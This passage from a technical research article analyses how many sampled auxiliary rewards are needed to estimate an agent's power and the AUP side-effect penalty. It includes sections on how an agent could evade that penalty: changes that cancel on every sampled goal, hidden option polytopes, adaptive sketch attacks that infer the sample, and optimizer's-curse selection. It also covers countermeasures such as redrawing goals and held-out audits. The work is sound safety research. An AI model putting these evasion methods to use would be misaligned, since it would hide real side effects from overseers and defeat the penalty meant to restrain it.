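So far the aim has been an accurate average, which doesn't rule out large losses for rare goals. To rule those out, an analyst would have to know the attainable utility of every goal in the family. Researchers working on transfer between tasks have studied nearly the same problem, which is how well an agent that has solved some goals can do on a new one.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard method. The successor features of a policy, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, are its expected feature totals when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the policy π afterwards. The policy's Q-value for any goal is then just

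$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

So once an agent has learned a policy's successor features, it can evaluate the policy on a new goal with one inner product.

Suppose the robot has solved only its original goal, with rewards of 0.3 in the corridor, 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. Its policy is to enter B. A new goal has rewards of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4 in the same three places. Entering B has totals (1, 0, 9), so the policy's value under the new goal is 0.1 + 9 × 0.4 = 3.7.

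The robot can do better than its old policy by using generalized policy improvement (GPI). It scores each available action by the highest Q-value that any policy in the library gives it, then takes the action with the highest score. If the robot enters A and then follows the old policy, which stays in any room it is in, the totals are (1, 9, 0) and the value is 8.2. With GPI, the robot therefore enters A, the best choice for the new goal, even though the only policy in the library enters B. Barreto and colleagues prove that with exact successor features, GPI does at least as well as every policy in the library.

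They also limit how much GPI can lose compared with the optimal policy. If the agent has solved goals $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and faces a new goal $w$, then at every state and action

$$Q^*_w(s,a) - Q^{\text{GPI}}_w(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\varphi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\right).$$

Here $\varphi_{\max}$ is the largest norm of the feature vector in any state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the library's Q-values (not the tolerance ε used elsewhere). If two goals are a distance $D$ apart, their rewards differ by at most $\varphi_{\max}D$ at each step, and by at most $\varphi_{\max}D/(1-\gamma)$ in total over the discounted future. The factor of 2 arises because this difference can both lower the value of the old goal's best policy and raise the value of another policy.

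This bound is very loose in the corridor. The two goals are 0.83 apart, so the bound allows a loss of 16.6, although no policy can collect more than 10 and GPI lost nothing. It is loose because it must hold even in the worst environment with the same numbers.

Barreto and colleagues point out that covering the space of weights with balls around solved goals gives a guarantee for any goal. How many balls does that take? Suppose the possible goals fill the unit ball, meaning all weight vectors of length at most 1, and every goal should be within 0.5 of a solved one. Choose goals one at a time, each more than 0.5 from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every goal is now within 0.5 of a chosen one, since otherwise it would fit too. Balls of radius 0.25 around the chosen goals don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1.25. Comparing volumes limits their number to

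$$\left(\frac{1.25}{0.25}\right)^d = 5^d.$$

That is 625 goals for $d$ = 4 and about 1.5 × 10¹¹ for $d$ = 16. The number grows exponentially with $d$ however the goals are placed. Each ball of radius 0.5 fills $1/2^d$ of the unit ball, so covering it takes at least $2^d$ goals, or 65,536 for $d$ = 16. A random sample needs more goals than a well-placed one, because many draws land in regions that other draws already cover.

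Even these numbers of goals guarantee little accuracy. If $\varphi_{\max}$ is 1 and the successor features are exact, multiplying the bound by 1 − γ gives a normalized loss of at most twice the distance. At a distance of 0.5, the bound allows a loss of 1 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. Limiting the loss to 0.05 requires a distance of 0.025, for which the same volume argument gives $81^d$ goals, or about 43 million for only four features.

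The table compares the three demands in a world whose state has $d$ binary features. The middle two columns use ε = δ = 0.05, and the last uses the much coarser distance of 0.5.

| Features $d$ | POWER at one state | POWER at all $2^d$ states | Every goal within 0.5 of a solved one (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 738 | 1,293 | 625 |
| 16 | 738 | 2,956 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 738 | 139,368 | about 10⁶⁹⁹ |

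Successor features can also help estimate the averages. For any sampled goal, the highest value among the library's policies is a lower bound on attainable utility, and computing it takes only a few inner products. An analyst could therefore solve 50 goals and evaluate the resulting library on 100,000 sampled ones. This almost eliminates the sampling error, but it underestimates POWER by the average gap between the library's best value and the optimal value.

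### Counting policies instead of goals

In the covering argument we count goals, even though many goals share the same optimal policy. The corridor has infinitely many goals, but three policies are enough to act optimally for all of them. A convex coverage set is a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every weighted sum of the features. Such a set gives the exact optimal value of every goal. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) notes that the size of this set also often grows exponentially with the number of reward features.

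Alegre and colleagues' own method reduces the number of policies by using the option keyboard, an earlier extension of GPI. The keyboard uses a second policy to choose which weights GPI should apply at each state, so the agent can switch between stored policies partway through a task. Alegre and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a library of policies, no larger than the convex coverage set, from which the keyboard can build an optimal policy for any weighted sum of the features. They assume that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover goals that penalize a feature unless the feature's negative is also included as a feature.

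At each round, the algorithm computes the corner weights, a finite list of goals that always includes the one on which the current library falls furthest short of optimal. It then learns a new policy for a corner goal that the keyboard can't yet solve, rather than for a randomly sampled goal. In Minecart, a standard test problem with three reward features, Alegre and colleagues came close to optimal performance with two or three stored policies. A version that picked goals uniformly at random also did well there, but did worse than the targeted version in a driving simulation with three features. In a robot-arm task with two to eight features, the targeted version's advantage over an older GPI method grew with the number of features, while its advantage over random goals shrank.

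These results make the exponential counts seem less prohibitive, but they cover at most eight features and measure average performance over a set of test goals, not the worst case. The method needed fewer policies, but it used half of its training interactions on the second one.

### When the environment changes or the library is wrong

The distance bound assumes that the environment's dynamics stay the same. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) identifies fixed dynamics and a single decision maker as the two premises behind successor features with GPI. An office violates both if the people in it react to what the robot does.

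*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to tasks that differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards. The extra terms grow quickly as the agent becomes more far-sighted. Suppose the new goal is identical to a solved one, all weights and features have length at most 1, γ is 0.99, and the next-state probabilities differ by at most 0.01 in total. One extra term alone then permits a normalized loss of 2, the entire range from −1 to 1, so the theorem no longer limits the loss, though the true loss may be tiny. An analyst who wants a guarantee for several versions of an environment may have to solve goals separately in each.

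Nikulski and colleagues' experiments also show why a library that yields good actions can still measure power poorly. They trained agents in a few versions of a 3×4 gridworld and tested them on unseen combinations of movement noise and step cost. The full method chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for an existing successor-feature method. A version trained only on changes in movement noise came second, at 91.3%, even though its Q-values had the largest average error of the four methods. To choose well, an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly, but POWER and the AUP penalty use the Q-values themselves.

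The error term $\epsilon$ in the distance bound matters for the same reason, and adding goals to a library doesn't reduce it. Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) point out in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual training rule for successor features can fail to converge when a neural network learns them, and that GPI's guarantees then become unreliable. Their alternative rule converges under stated conditions and had the highest final return in all five environments they tested.

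### Effective dimension

All these counts treat the features as if they varied independently, and the union bound treats the error at each state as if it were unrelated to the errors at other states. In real environments, features and errors are less independent than this. The effective dimension, which is the number of dimensions that make a noticeable difference, can be much smaller than $d$.

Suppose goals have 16 weights, but only four vary freely within a unit ball, while the other twelve together form a vector no longer than 0.1. Covering the four large directions to within 0.49 and ignoring the rest is enough to bring every goal within 0.5 of a solved one. That takes at most 667 goals instead of 1.5 × 10¹¹. Correlated features often produce this pattern. If battery level, motor temperature and running time always rise and fall together, their three weights act almost like one.

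In one experiment, for example, Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach four target positions and tested it on eight others. Each of the twelve features represented the distance to one target, and each goal put all its weight on a single feature. Any two goals were therefore √2 apart, too far for the distance bound to guarantee anything. But performance on the eight unseen targets improved as the agent trained on the other four. All twelve distances depend on where the arm's tip is, so the problem has far fewer than twelve independent dimensions.

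The number of goals to solve also depends on the shape of the set of goals. Suppose the absolute values of a goal's weights, rather than their squares, add up to at most 1. With 16 features, every such goal is a mixture of 32 base goals, each of which is to increase or decrease one feature. If we draw four base goals at random, using their shares in the mixture as probabilities, the expected squared distance between their average and the intended goal is at most 1/4, so at least one choice of four comes within 0.5. There are 52,360 ways to choose four base goals with repeats, and solving for each of their averages covers every goal. The number to solve grows roughly as $d^4$ instead of $5^d$. Vershynin notes in *High-Dimensional Probability and Applications in Data Science* that covering numbers are usually exponential in the dimension but small for shapes with few corners.

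Mean width also reflects this difference. *Estimation in high dimensions* (2014) relates mean width to complexity and effective dimension, and *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (2016) describes how much narrower the set with few corners is than the ball. In 10,000 dimensions, the ball extends about 100 units in a random Gaussian direction, and the set with few corners about 4.

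The environment also affects which features are worth including. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the small set of features that gives the best expected performance on random goals. These features are the same whether the goal is to reach a random state, to maximize independent Gaussian rewards at every state, or to maximize a few rewards scattered at random. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, they capture broad, long-distance patterns in the rewards and leave out fine local detail. This suggests that a far-sighted agent's power could have a low effective dimension even when the rewards are pure noise. But Ollivier assumes policies that stay close to a reference policy, whereas POWER assumes optimal ones. The result also concerns average performance, so an agent using these features can still do badly on a goal that depends on the omitted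 detail.

Leaving out features introduces an error that is easy to bound. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when the features can't reproduce a reward exactly, successor features still work with the best linear approximation to it. If the approximation is off by at most η in every state, the normalized value of every policy is off by at most η, and so is attainable utility. An analyst can therefore use a much smaller $d$ by accepting a small known error.

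Reversibility is often the useful structure for maps of POWER. If the robot in the room with 1,000 switches can flip any switch back and forth, one per step, it can get from any state to any other within 1,000 steps. By the argument for reversible moves, the normalized attainable utility of any goal then differs between two states by at most $1-\gamma^{1000}$, which is just under 0.01 for a very patient agent with γ = 0.99999. The analyst can therefore estimate POWER at one state to within 0.03 and use the result everywhere. The estimate and the true value each shift by at most 0.01 between states, so the total error stays within 0.05. This approach takes 2,050 rewards instead of 139,000.

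If 20 of the 1,000 switches are fuses that stay blown once they blow, states with the same fuses intact still have nearly equal POWER. The union bound then only has to cover the $2^{20}$ patterns of fuses, and about 9,800 sampled rewards are enough. This saving disappears for a less patient agent. At γ = 0.99, rewards a thousand steps away are discounted to almost nothing, so switches that take that long to reset have nearly the same effect on POWER as fuses.

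An analyst who doesn't know the effective dimension can look for signs of it by splitting the sampled rewards into two halves, making a map of POWER from each, and finding the state where the maps differ most. If two maps from 500 rewards each never differ by more than 0.02, the union bound is probably far too pessimistic for that environment. Repeating the split at random strengthens the evidence. This works when the map is small enough to check every state. With $2^{1000}$ states that is impossible, and finding the largest difference becomes an optimization problem.

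## Theory: an agent that optimizes against the sample

An agent trained with a sampled penalty, like the robot that bricks up room A, tends to favor behaviour whose penalty the sample underestimates.

### Selection without intent

This doesn't take a clever agent. Suppose a developer trains $M$ policies, estimates the penalty of each with the same $k$ sampled rewards, and keeps the policy with the lowest estimate. Suppose also that all $M$ policies have the same true penalty, so only sampling error separates them. If σ is the standard deviation of the penalty across goals, each estimate has a standard error of $s = \sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Let $X_j$ be the amount by which the sample underestimates policy $j$, and treat it as normal. For any positive $t$,

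$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_j X_j]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\max_j X_j}\right] \le \sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tX_j}\right] = M e^{t^2s^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of $M$ positive numbers with their sum. Taking logarithms and setting $t = \sqrt{2\ln M}/s$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j X_j\right] \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{k}}.$$

For a million candidate policies and σ = 0.2 (close to the 0.19 of the three-option corridor), the limit is 0.47 with 5 sampled rewards, 0.19 with 30 and 0.03 with 1,000. With only five rewards, a policy whose true penalty is 0.5 could look almost harmless. If the million errors are independent, the bias is close to the limit (about 4.9 standard errors instead of 5.3). Similar policies have correlated errors, which makes the bias smaller. The normal approximation is rough this far into the tail of an average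 of five draws. For bounded penalties, Hoeffding's lemma gives a rigorous limit, with half the range of the penalties in place of σ.

The bias is easy to reduce when $M$ is known. Keeping it below 0.05 takes $2\sigma^2\ln M/0.05^2$ rewards. That is 442 rewards for a million candidates and about 1,030 for all 95 trillion policies of an agent with 5 actions and 20 states.

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected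 an error in their simulations. For penalties, the bias is therefore worst among policies that are about equally harmful.

A developer can correct for the curse by shrinking every estimate towards a typical value. This gives a more accurate forecast of the penalty. But if all the estimates are equally noisy and get the same correction, their order stays the same, so the developer still deploys the same policy.

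The bias also appears when an algorithm optimizes over every policy at once. Operations researchers call it sample average approximation when they replace an expected cost $J(\pi)$ with its average over $k$ draws, $\hat J_k(\pi)$, and minimize that instead. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that minimizes the sample average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_\pi \hat J_k(\pi)\right] \;\le\; \min_\pi J(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[J(\hat\pi)\right].$$

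The left-hand inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ has a sample cost no higher than that of the truly best policy, and the right-hand one holds because no policy has a lower true cost than the best one. So the estimated minimum cost is too low on average, while $\hat\pi$ is worse than the best policy. The 2020 version of the AUP penalty fits this pattern because a policy's total discounted penalty is a plain average over the auxiliary rewards. The bias never grows as $k$ increases. This is because an average over $k+1$ draws equals the average of its $k+1$ leave-one-out averages, and the minimum of an average is at least the average of the minima.

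### Changes that cancel on every sampled goal

The bound on selection bias still holds when the agent deliberately exploits the sample, provided $M$ counts every policy the agent could adopt. In a rich environment, that makes $M$ so large that a few dozen sampled rewards give no useful guarantee.

Suppose again that each goal is a list of weights on $d$ features. Suppose also that an action changes every list of feature totals the agent could collect by the same vector $\Delta$. The attainable utility of a goal $w$ then changes by $w\cdot\Delta$. If the number of sampled goals $k$ is less than $d$, the equations $w_1\cdot\Delta = 0,\dots,w_k\cdot\Delta = 0$ have a nonzero solution, and the solutions form a space of at least $d-k$ dimensions.

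For example, let the features be parcels delivered, battery charge and rooms cleaned, and let the two sampled goals have weights (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). An action that adds two parcels, uses one unit of charge and cleans one more room changes the first goal's value by 2 − 2 = 0 and the second's by −1 + 1 = 0. The AUP penalty is zero, although the action lowers the value of a goal that depends only on battery charge by 1.

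Suppose the weights are independent standard normal draws. If the agent chooses the change Δ before the goals are sampled, $w\cdot\Delta$ is normal with a standard deviation equal to the length of Δ. Its absolute value averages 0.80 times that length, with a standard deviation of 0.60 times the length. A penalty estimate from 30 goals therefore has a typical error of 14%, regardless of the number of features. But if there are more than 30 features and the agent can choose Δ after learning the sampled goals, it can make the estimate zero for a change of any size.

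### The polytope of hidden options

Most actions don't just shift the agent's options. They add some and remove others, and attainable utility depends only on the best option for each goal. If the agent's attainable utility for a sampled goal $w_i$ is $h_i$, then every list of totals ψ that it can reach satisfies

$$\psi\cdot w_i \le h_i \qquad (i = 1,\dots,k).$$

These inequalities confine the attainable set to a polytope, a region with flat faces, and each sampled goal contributes one face. The agent could expand its options to fill the whole polytope without changing any sampled value.

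With $k \le d$, the polytope is unbounded. If the sampled weight vectors are linearly independent, some direction $u$ satisfies $w_i\cdot u = -1$ for every $i$, and moving along it never violates an inequality. If they are dependent, some direction is orthogonal to all of them, and moving along it never violates an inequality either. For example, two sampled goals that value more parcels and more charge do not limit the agent's ability to destroy parcels or drain batteries. In practice, only physical limits on the feature totals stop the hidden options from growing.

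The polytope can be bounded only if there are more goals than features. Even then, it is unbounded if all the sampled goals lie on one side of some plane through the origin. If opposite goals are equally likely, Wendel's theorem gives the probability of this, which is exactly 1/2 when $k = 2d$.

With two features, we can calculate how much power can change undetected when the polytope is bounded. Let the agent's true attainable set be a disc of radius 1, and let all goals have unit length and be equally likely to point in any direction. Average attainable utility is then 1. In two dimensions, the average distance that a convex set extends from the origin equals its perimeter divided by 2π (Cauchy's formula). With $k$ evenly spaced sampled goals, the polytope is a regular polygon drawn around the disc. Its perimeter is $2k\tan(\pi/k)$, so average attainable utility can rise to $(k/\pi)\tan(\pi/k)$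 without changing any sampled value. The agent can also give up options without changing these values, as long as it keeps the $k$ points where the disc touches the polygon. If it keeps only the smaller polygon with those corners, average attainable utility falls to $(k/\pi)\sin(\pi/k)$.

| Sampled goals $k$ | Largest hidden rise in average power | Largest hidden fall from giving up options |
|---|---|---|
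| 3 | 65% | 17% |
| 4 | 27% | 10% |
| 5 | 16% | 6% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The problem is harder with many features than the two-feature case suggests. With 100 features and 200 evenly placed goals, one to increase and one to decrease each feature, the polytope around the unit ball is a cube, and average attainable utility can rise from 1 to about 8.

A million random goals would still leave a large gap. An agent that starts at the centre and moves in the direction of a new goal reaches a face of the polytope at a distance of $1/c$, where $c$ is the largest inner product between the new goal and any sampled one. For a million random unit-length goals in 100 dimensions, $c$ averages at most $\sqrt{2\ln 10^6/100}$, or 0.53, so average attainable utility can rise to at least 1.9. By the same argument, limiting the hidden rise to 5% would take more than $10^{19}$ goals.

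### How much room real environments leave

The union bound requires only about 14,600 rewards to cover all $2^{100}$ states in a world with 100 binary features. Each state in a given environment has one attainable set, so the bound has to cover at most $2^{100}$ sets. The polytope argument gives a much larger figure because it assumes that the agent can reshape its options into any convex set, and there are vastly more of those.

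No real environment allows that much freedom. An agent can only combine the side effects of its actions, and each sampled goal adds an equation that the combination must satisfy. To be sure of cancelling a change exactly on $k$ sampled goals, the agent needs more than $k$ side effects that it can adjust independently. The robot in the corridor has three actions and almost no way to compensate for anything. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough, but their agents could only move in four directions or wait, for at most 20 steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can trade, build tools or write programs.

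However, an agent can hide most of a change without fine control. Suppose a robot can't do its task without disturbing 20 separate features, but can choose whether to raise or lower each one by 1. That gives about a million combinations, and with standard normal weights, each has a true penalty of about 3.6. With 5 sampled goals, an average of two combinations have an estimated penalty of 0.2 or less. With 30 sampled goals, more than the number of features, an average of two have an estimated penalty of 1.6 or less, which is still less than half the true penalty.

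Compensating also takes time, because the agent has to cause extra side effects that its task doesn't call for. It benefits the agent only if the reduction in the penalty outweighs the delay. A higher λ gives the true penalty more weight, but it also increases what the agent gains by finding a combination of side effects that the sample underestimates.

### Learning the sample from the penalty alone

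The analysis so far assumes that the agent knows the sampled goals. This holds for a planning agent that uses the auxiliary Q-values, but an agent trained only on its total reward has to infer the goals from the penalties it receives. Two lines of research in statistics and computer science address how quickly this can happen.

Adaptive data analysis studies analysts who choose their next question after seeing the answers to earlier ones on the same data. Here, the data points are the $k$ sampled goals, and each question is about the average effect of some change. According to *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017), the expected worst error over $q$ questions grows as $\sqrt{(\ln q)/k}$ if the questions are fixed in advance, but can be as large as order $\sqrt{q/k}$ if they are chosen adaptively.

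Suppose a robot can cause 100 side effects, each in either of two opposite directions. Each side effect raises or lowers the value of each goal by 1, with equal probability, so none changes average power. The robot's power is estimated from 100 sampled goals. When the robot tests the side effects one at a time, chance makes each appear to change average power by about 0.08. After this single round of tests, the robot carries out all 100, each in the direction that looked like a loss. The estimated loss is about 8, while the true average change is zero. For a combination fixed in advance, the typical error would be 1. Under a penalty on changes in average power, the robot could use this apparent loss to offset a real gain of 8 for every goal. Smith describes an analyst who does the same with a classifier on pure noise. When the analyst asks as many questions as there are data points, the classifier's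 reported accuracy is 67%, though its true accuracy is 50%.

The other line of research concerns linear sketches, which multiply a long vector by a matrix with few rows and keep only the result. The sampled weights form such a matrix, and the sketch of a shift Δ is the set of changes it causes in attainable utility. When the weights are normally distributed, the AUP penalty is an estimate of the length of Δ, and estimating lengths is a standard use of sketches.

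*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) proves that no linear sketch can reliably estimate the lengths of polynomially many adaptively chosen vectors unless it has almost as many rows as the vectors have entries. The attacker in the proof learns only whether the estimator calls a vector long or short. It submits random vectors and keeps those called long, which tend to align slightly more with the directions the sketch measures. Combining many of these vectors recovers one such direction almost exactly. The attacker then repeats the process among the remaining directions until the sketch detects almost nothing in those left. The attack takes a polynomial but enormous number of vectors, since each round of the proof uses a number that grows at least as the tenth power of the dimension.

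The later paper *The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) gives an attack that needs far fewer queries, about $k^2$ up to logarithmic factors for a matrix with $k$ rows. Each query combines a random amount of one feature with random noise spread over many others. The attacker multiplies each noise vector by the answer, +1 or −1, and adds up the results. Either a fixed share of the answers were wrong, or the sum is a vector on which the best estimator for such queries fails badly. No attack can do much better, because estimators that protect the matrix, for example by adding noise to their answers, stay accurate for about $k^2$ adaptive queries. An attacker that fixes all its queries in advance needs exponentially many.

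*On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual CountSketch estimator fails after a number of queries on the order of the sketch's size, while a robust version allows quadratically many. The AUP penalty adds no noise, so it resembles the usual, unprotected estimator. For 30 auxiliary rewards, $k^2$ is 900, while training in *Conservative Agency* can involve up to 120,000 penalties (6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps).

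That comparison overstates the danger, because the attacks assume the attacker can submit any vector. An agent can test only the changes its actions cause, and in a small gridworld most of the 120,000 penalties repeat earlier ones. Outside a simulator, the agent can't undo an irreversible change to try another. The sketching results also assume that the sampled values respond linearly, which is true of shifts but not of changes that add or remove options. Whole-number features, such as parcels or switches, give little protection, because *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends Hardt and Woodruff's attack to integer vectors and matrices.

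An agent could learn to exploit the sample without anyone designing it to. Some training methods perturb a policy at random, weight each perturbation by the reward that followed, and add up the results, which is close to the calculation in Ahmadian and colleagues' attack. Such a method could drift towards changes that the sample underestimates. A planning agent that already has the auxiliary Q-values needs no queries, so the limits on what an attacker can learn by querying don't protect against it.

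The positive results carry over more easily because they hold whichever questions the analyst chooses. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a uniform guarantee over a limited class of questions has this property.

For unrestricted questions, adding random noise to each answer lowers the number of data points needed from order $q/\varepsilon^2$ to order $\sqrt q/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, a million adaptive questions with an error of 0.1 would take about 100,000 sampled goals instead of 100 million. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and Smith, 2015) also proves upper bounds for questions whose answer is the solution to an optimization problem, which is closer to what a penalized agent computes.

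Another method needs a sample that grows only logarithmically with the number of questions, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible data points. If there is one possible goal for every setting of 100 binary weights, there are 2^100 possible data points, so the method would take too long to run. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, show that this method's sample size is nearly the smallest possible for any method whose answers are accurate for both the sample and the population.

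### Redrawing the sample

Adaptive data analysis assumes that data is scarce, but a designer who has chosen a goal distribution can draw new goals at any time, using only more computation. The designer can therefore redraw the sample instead of keeping it fixed, for instance by using new auxiliary rewards in every episode.

If the draw is independent of what the agent does, the expected penalty for every policy equals its true average, even when only one new goal is drawn at a time. An agent that maximizes expected reward then optimizes against the true average and has no lasting gap between the sample and that average to exploit. Redrawing doesn't remove the bias in the scaled version of AUP. The agent also must not know the current goals when it chooses an action. Otherwise it could choose actions whose effects those goals don't measure, and do the same after the next draw.

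Over a finite training run, the agent can still overfit to the goals drawn so far, but there are many more of them than in a fixed sample. *Conservative Agency* used 30 goals by default, whereas drawing a new one each episode would give 6,000 over its training run. Cycling through a stored pool of 1,000 goals doesn't have the same effect, because the pool is itself a fixed sample.

Redrawing the goals adds noise to the reward and requires more computation. With $k$ new goals at each step, the noise has a standard deviation of $\lambda\sigma/\sqrt k$ and is unrelated to the agent's behaviour, so learning takes longer. Every new goal also needs its own Q-function, so redrawing 30 goals in each of 6,000 episodes requires 180,000 Q-functions instead of 30.

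Sharing experience between goals reduces the total data needed to learn them. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that explores an environment once without any reward, then computes near-optimal policies for any number of adaptively chosen reward functions without collecting more data. The amount of exploration grows as $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions, compared with $SA/\varepsilon^2$ for a single known reward. Ignoring constants and episode length, covering all goals in a 20-state world takes about 20 times as much data as covering one.

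The designer still has to solve the learned model for each goal. Jin and colleagues' guarantee also concerns performance from the start of an episode, so it allows large errors in states no policy is likely to reach. An AUP penalty that uses Q-values in those states could be wrong. Errors in a fixed library of successor features would also persist from one draw to the next.

Redrawing the auxiliary rewards is easier than redrawing the matrix in sketching. Hardt and Woodruff mention earlier work that handled adaptive inputs by drawing a new matrix, and note that this may be impossible when only the old sketch of the data remains. A designer with a simulator can always evaluate new goals. This may be harder in the physical world, since learning a new goal's Q-function may require experience that the agent no longer has.

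### Held-out rewards for audits

A developer can also keep the training sample as it is and check the finished policy on rewards not used in training. The policy doesn't depend on these held-out rewards, so the sample size that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one fixed state applies, no matter how the agent exploited the training sample. 185 held-out rewards are enough for a tolerance of 0.1 when the penalty is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

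A held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the policy fails and the developer retrains it until it passes, the resulting policy depends on the held-out rewards too. Dwork and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 training points and 10,000 held-out points, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label. Their analyst keeps only attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign and is large enough on both sets, and builds a classifier from the 500 strongest. Its accuracy on the held-out set is over 63%, though no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%.

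The safest remedy is to use new rewards for each audit. For 1,000 audits, keeping the overall failure probability at 0.05 takes 530 rewards per audit at the same tolerance, or 530,000 in all. Revealing less information is cheaper. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate method answers each yes-or-no question with a single bit and stops once too many answers reveal a problem. In an audit, that bit can be whether the policy's penalty is within a limit. If there are $m$ audits and the developer stops after $B$ failures, there are at most about $m^B$ possible records of results before any given audit, and the developer's next policy depends on the held-out rewards only through that record. A union bound over all the policies that could come up gives

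$$k = \frac{\ln(2m^{B+1}/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 audits with up to 10 failures, at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the developer needs about 4,000 held-out rewards. But the developer sees only whether each audit passes or fails, not which goals the policy harmed, and has to replace the set after the tenth failure.

Dwork and colleagues' other method, Thresholdout, gives numerical answers. It compares the training average with the held-out average and returns the training value if the two are close. Otherwise it returns the held-out value with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. The number of questions it can answer is exponential in the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than the square of that size. However, for 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 0.1 and a budget of one, the proof requires about 1.7 million held-out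 rewards. In the experiment with random labels, Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires, and 10,000 held-out points were enough to prevent overfitting. For auditing power, where new goals are available, the proven guarantee requires more rewards than drawing new ones every time.

### Penalizing the worst sampled goal

An average can hide large losses, so the designer could instead penalize the largest change for any sampled goal. This stops the agent from sacrificing a few sampled goals for the rest. Designers who combine several learned reward models and use the lowest estimate follow a similar rule.

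This rule doesn't help with changes that cancel on every sampled goal, because the largest of $k$ zeros is zero. It also needs a larger sample when the agent has many options. For one action chosen in advance, 299 sampled goals have a 95% chance of including one from the worst-affected 1%. For the same sample to do this for all $M$ possible actions, a union bound requires $M(0.99)^k \le 0.05$, which takes 1,673 goals for a million actions.

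The main drawback is excessive caution. Almost every action is bad for some goal, and the worst result for any sampled goal gets worse as the sample grows. In the conveyor-belt example, the normalized difference between the two rooms averages 1/3 across goals, regardless of the sample size. The expected largest difference is 0.63 with 5 goals, 0.84 with 30 and 0.97 with 1,000. A value of λ that works with 5 goals may stop the agent from acting with 1,000, so the designer has to set λ and $k$ together.

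Averaging over the worst tenth of the sampled goals is less extreme, and that average stabilizes as the sample grows. But it uses only a tenth of the sample, so it generally needs several times as many goals for the same accuracy. Either rule also works with redrawn goals. If the designer penalizes the worst loss among 30 new goals at each step, the agent has no fixed set to exploit and can't ignore rare losses entirely. A loss that affects 1% of goals has a 26% chance of affecting at least one of the 30, and when it does, the penalty reflects its full size. However, the reward is much noisier than it would be if the penalty used the average of the same 30 goals.

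## Errors that more sampled rewards do not remove

The sample sizes in the earlier sections assume that the analyst knows the exact attainable utility of every sampled goal, that the goals cover everything that matters, and that the penalty measures the right thing. If one of these assumptions fails, the estimate still converges as $k$ grows, but to a number that differs from the true one by some bias. A larger sample does not reveal this bias, because repeated estimates still agree more closely with one another as $k$ grows.

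### Noisy Q-values

Outside toy environments, agents learn their Q-values from experience, and learned values contain errors. Suppose an action changes nothing for any goal, but the estimated difference between acting and doing nothing has Gaussian noise η with a standard deviation τ of 0.1. Positive and negative errors are equally common, so their plain average over many goals approaches zero. The AUP penalty averages absolute values, which can't cancel. The mean absolute value of Gaussian noise is

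$$\mathbb{E}|\eta| = \tau\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\tau,$$

so the penalty settles at about 0.08. With 30 auxiliary rewards it is 0.08, give or take 0.011. With 1,000 it is 0.08, give or take 0.002.

If the action really changes every goal's attainable utility by Δ, the average penalty is

$$\tau\sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-\Delta^2/2\tau^2} + \Delta\left(1 - 2\Phi(-\Delta/\tau)\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. At τ = 0.1 this gives:

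| True change Δ | Penalty with unlimited auxiliary rewards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 |
| 0.05 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 0.117 |
| 0.2 | 0.202 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 |

Noise adds most to the penalties of harmless actions and almost nothing to those of harmful ones. The penalty for an action with a true change of 0.1 should be 0.1 higher than the penalty for a harmless action, but it is only 0.037 higher.

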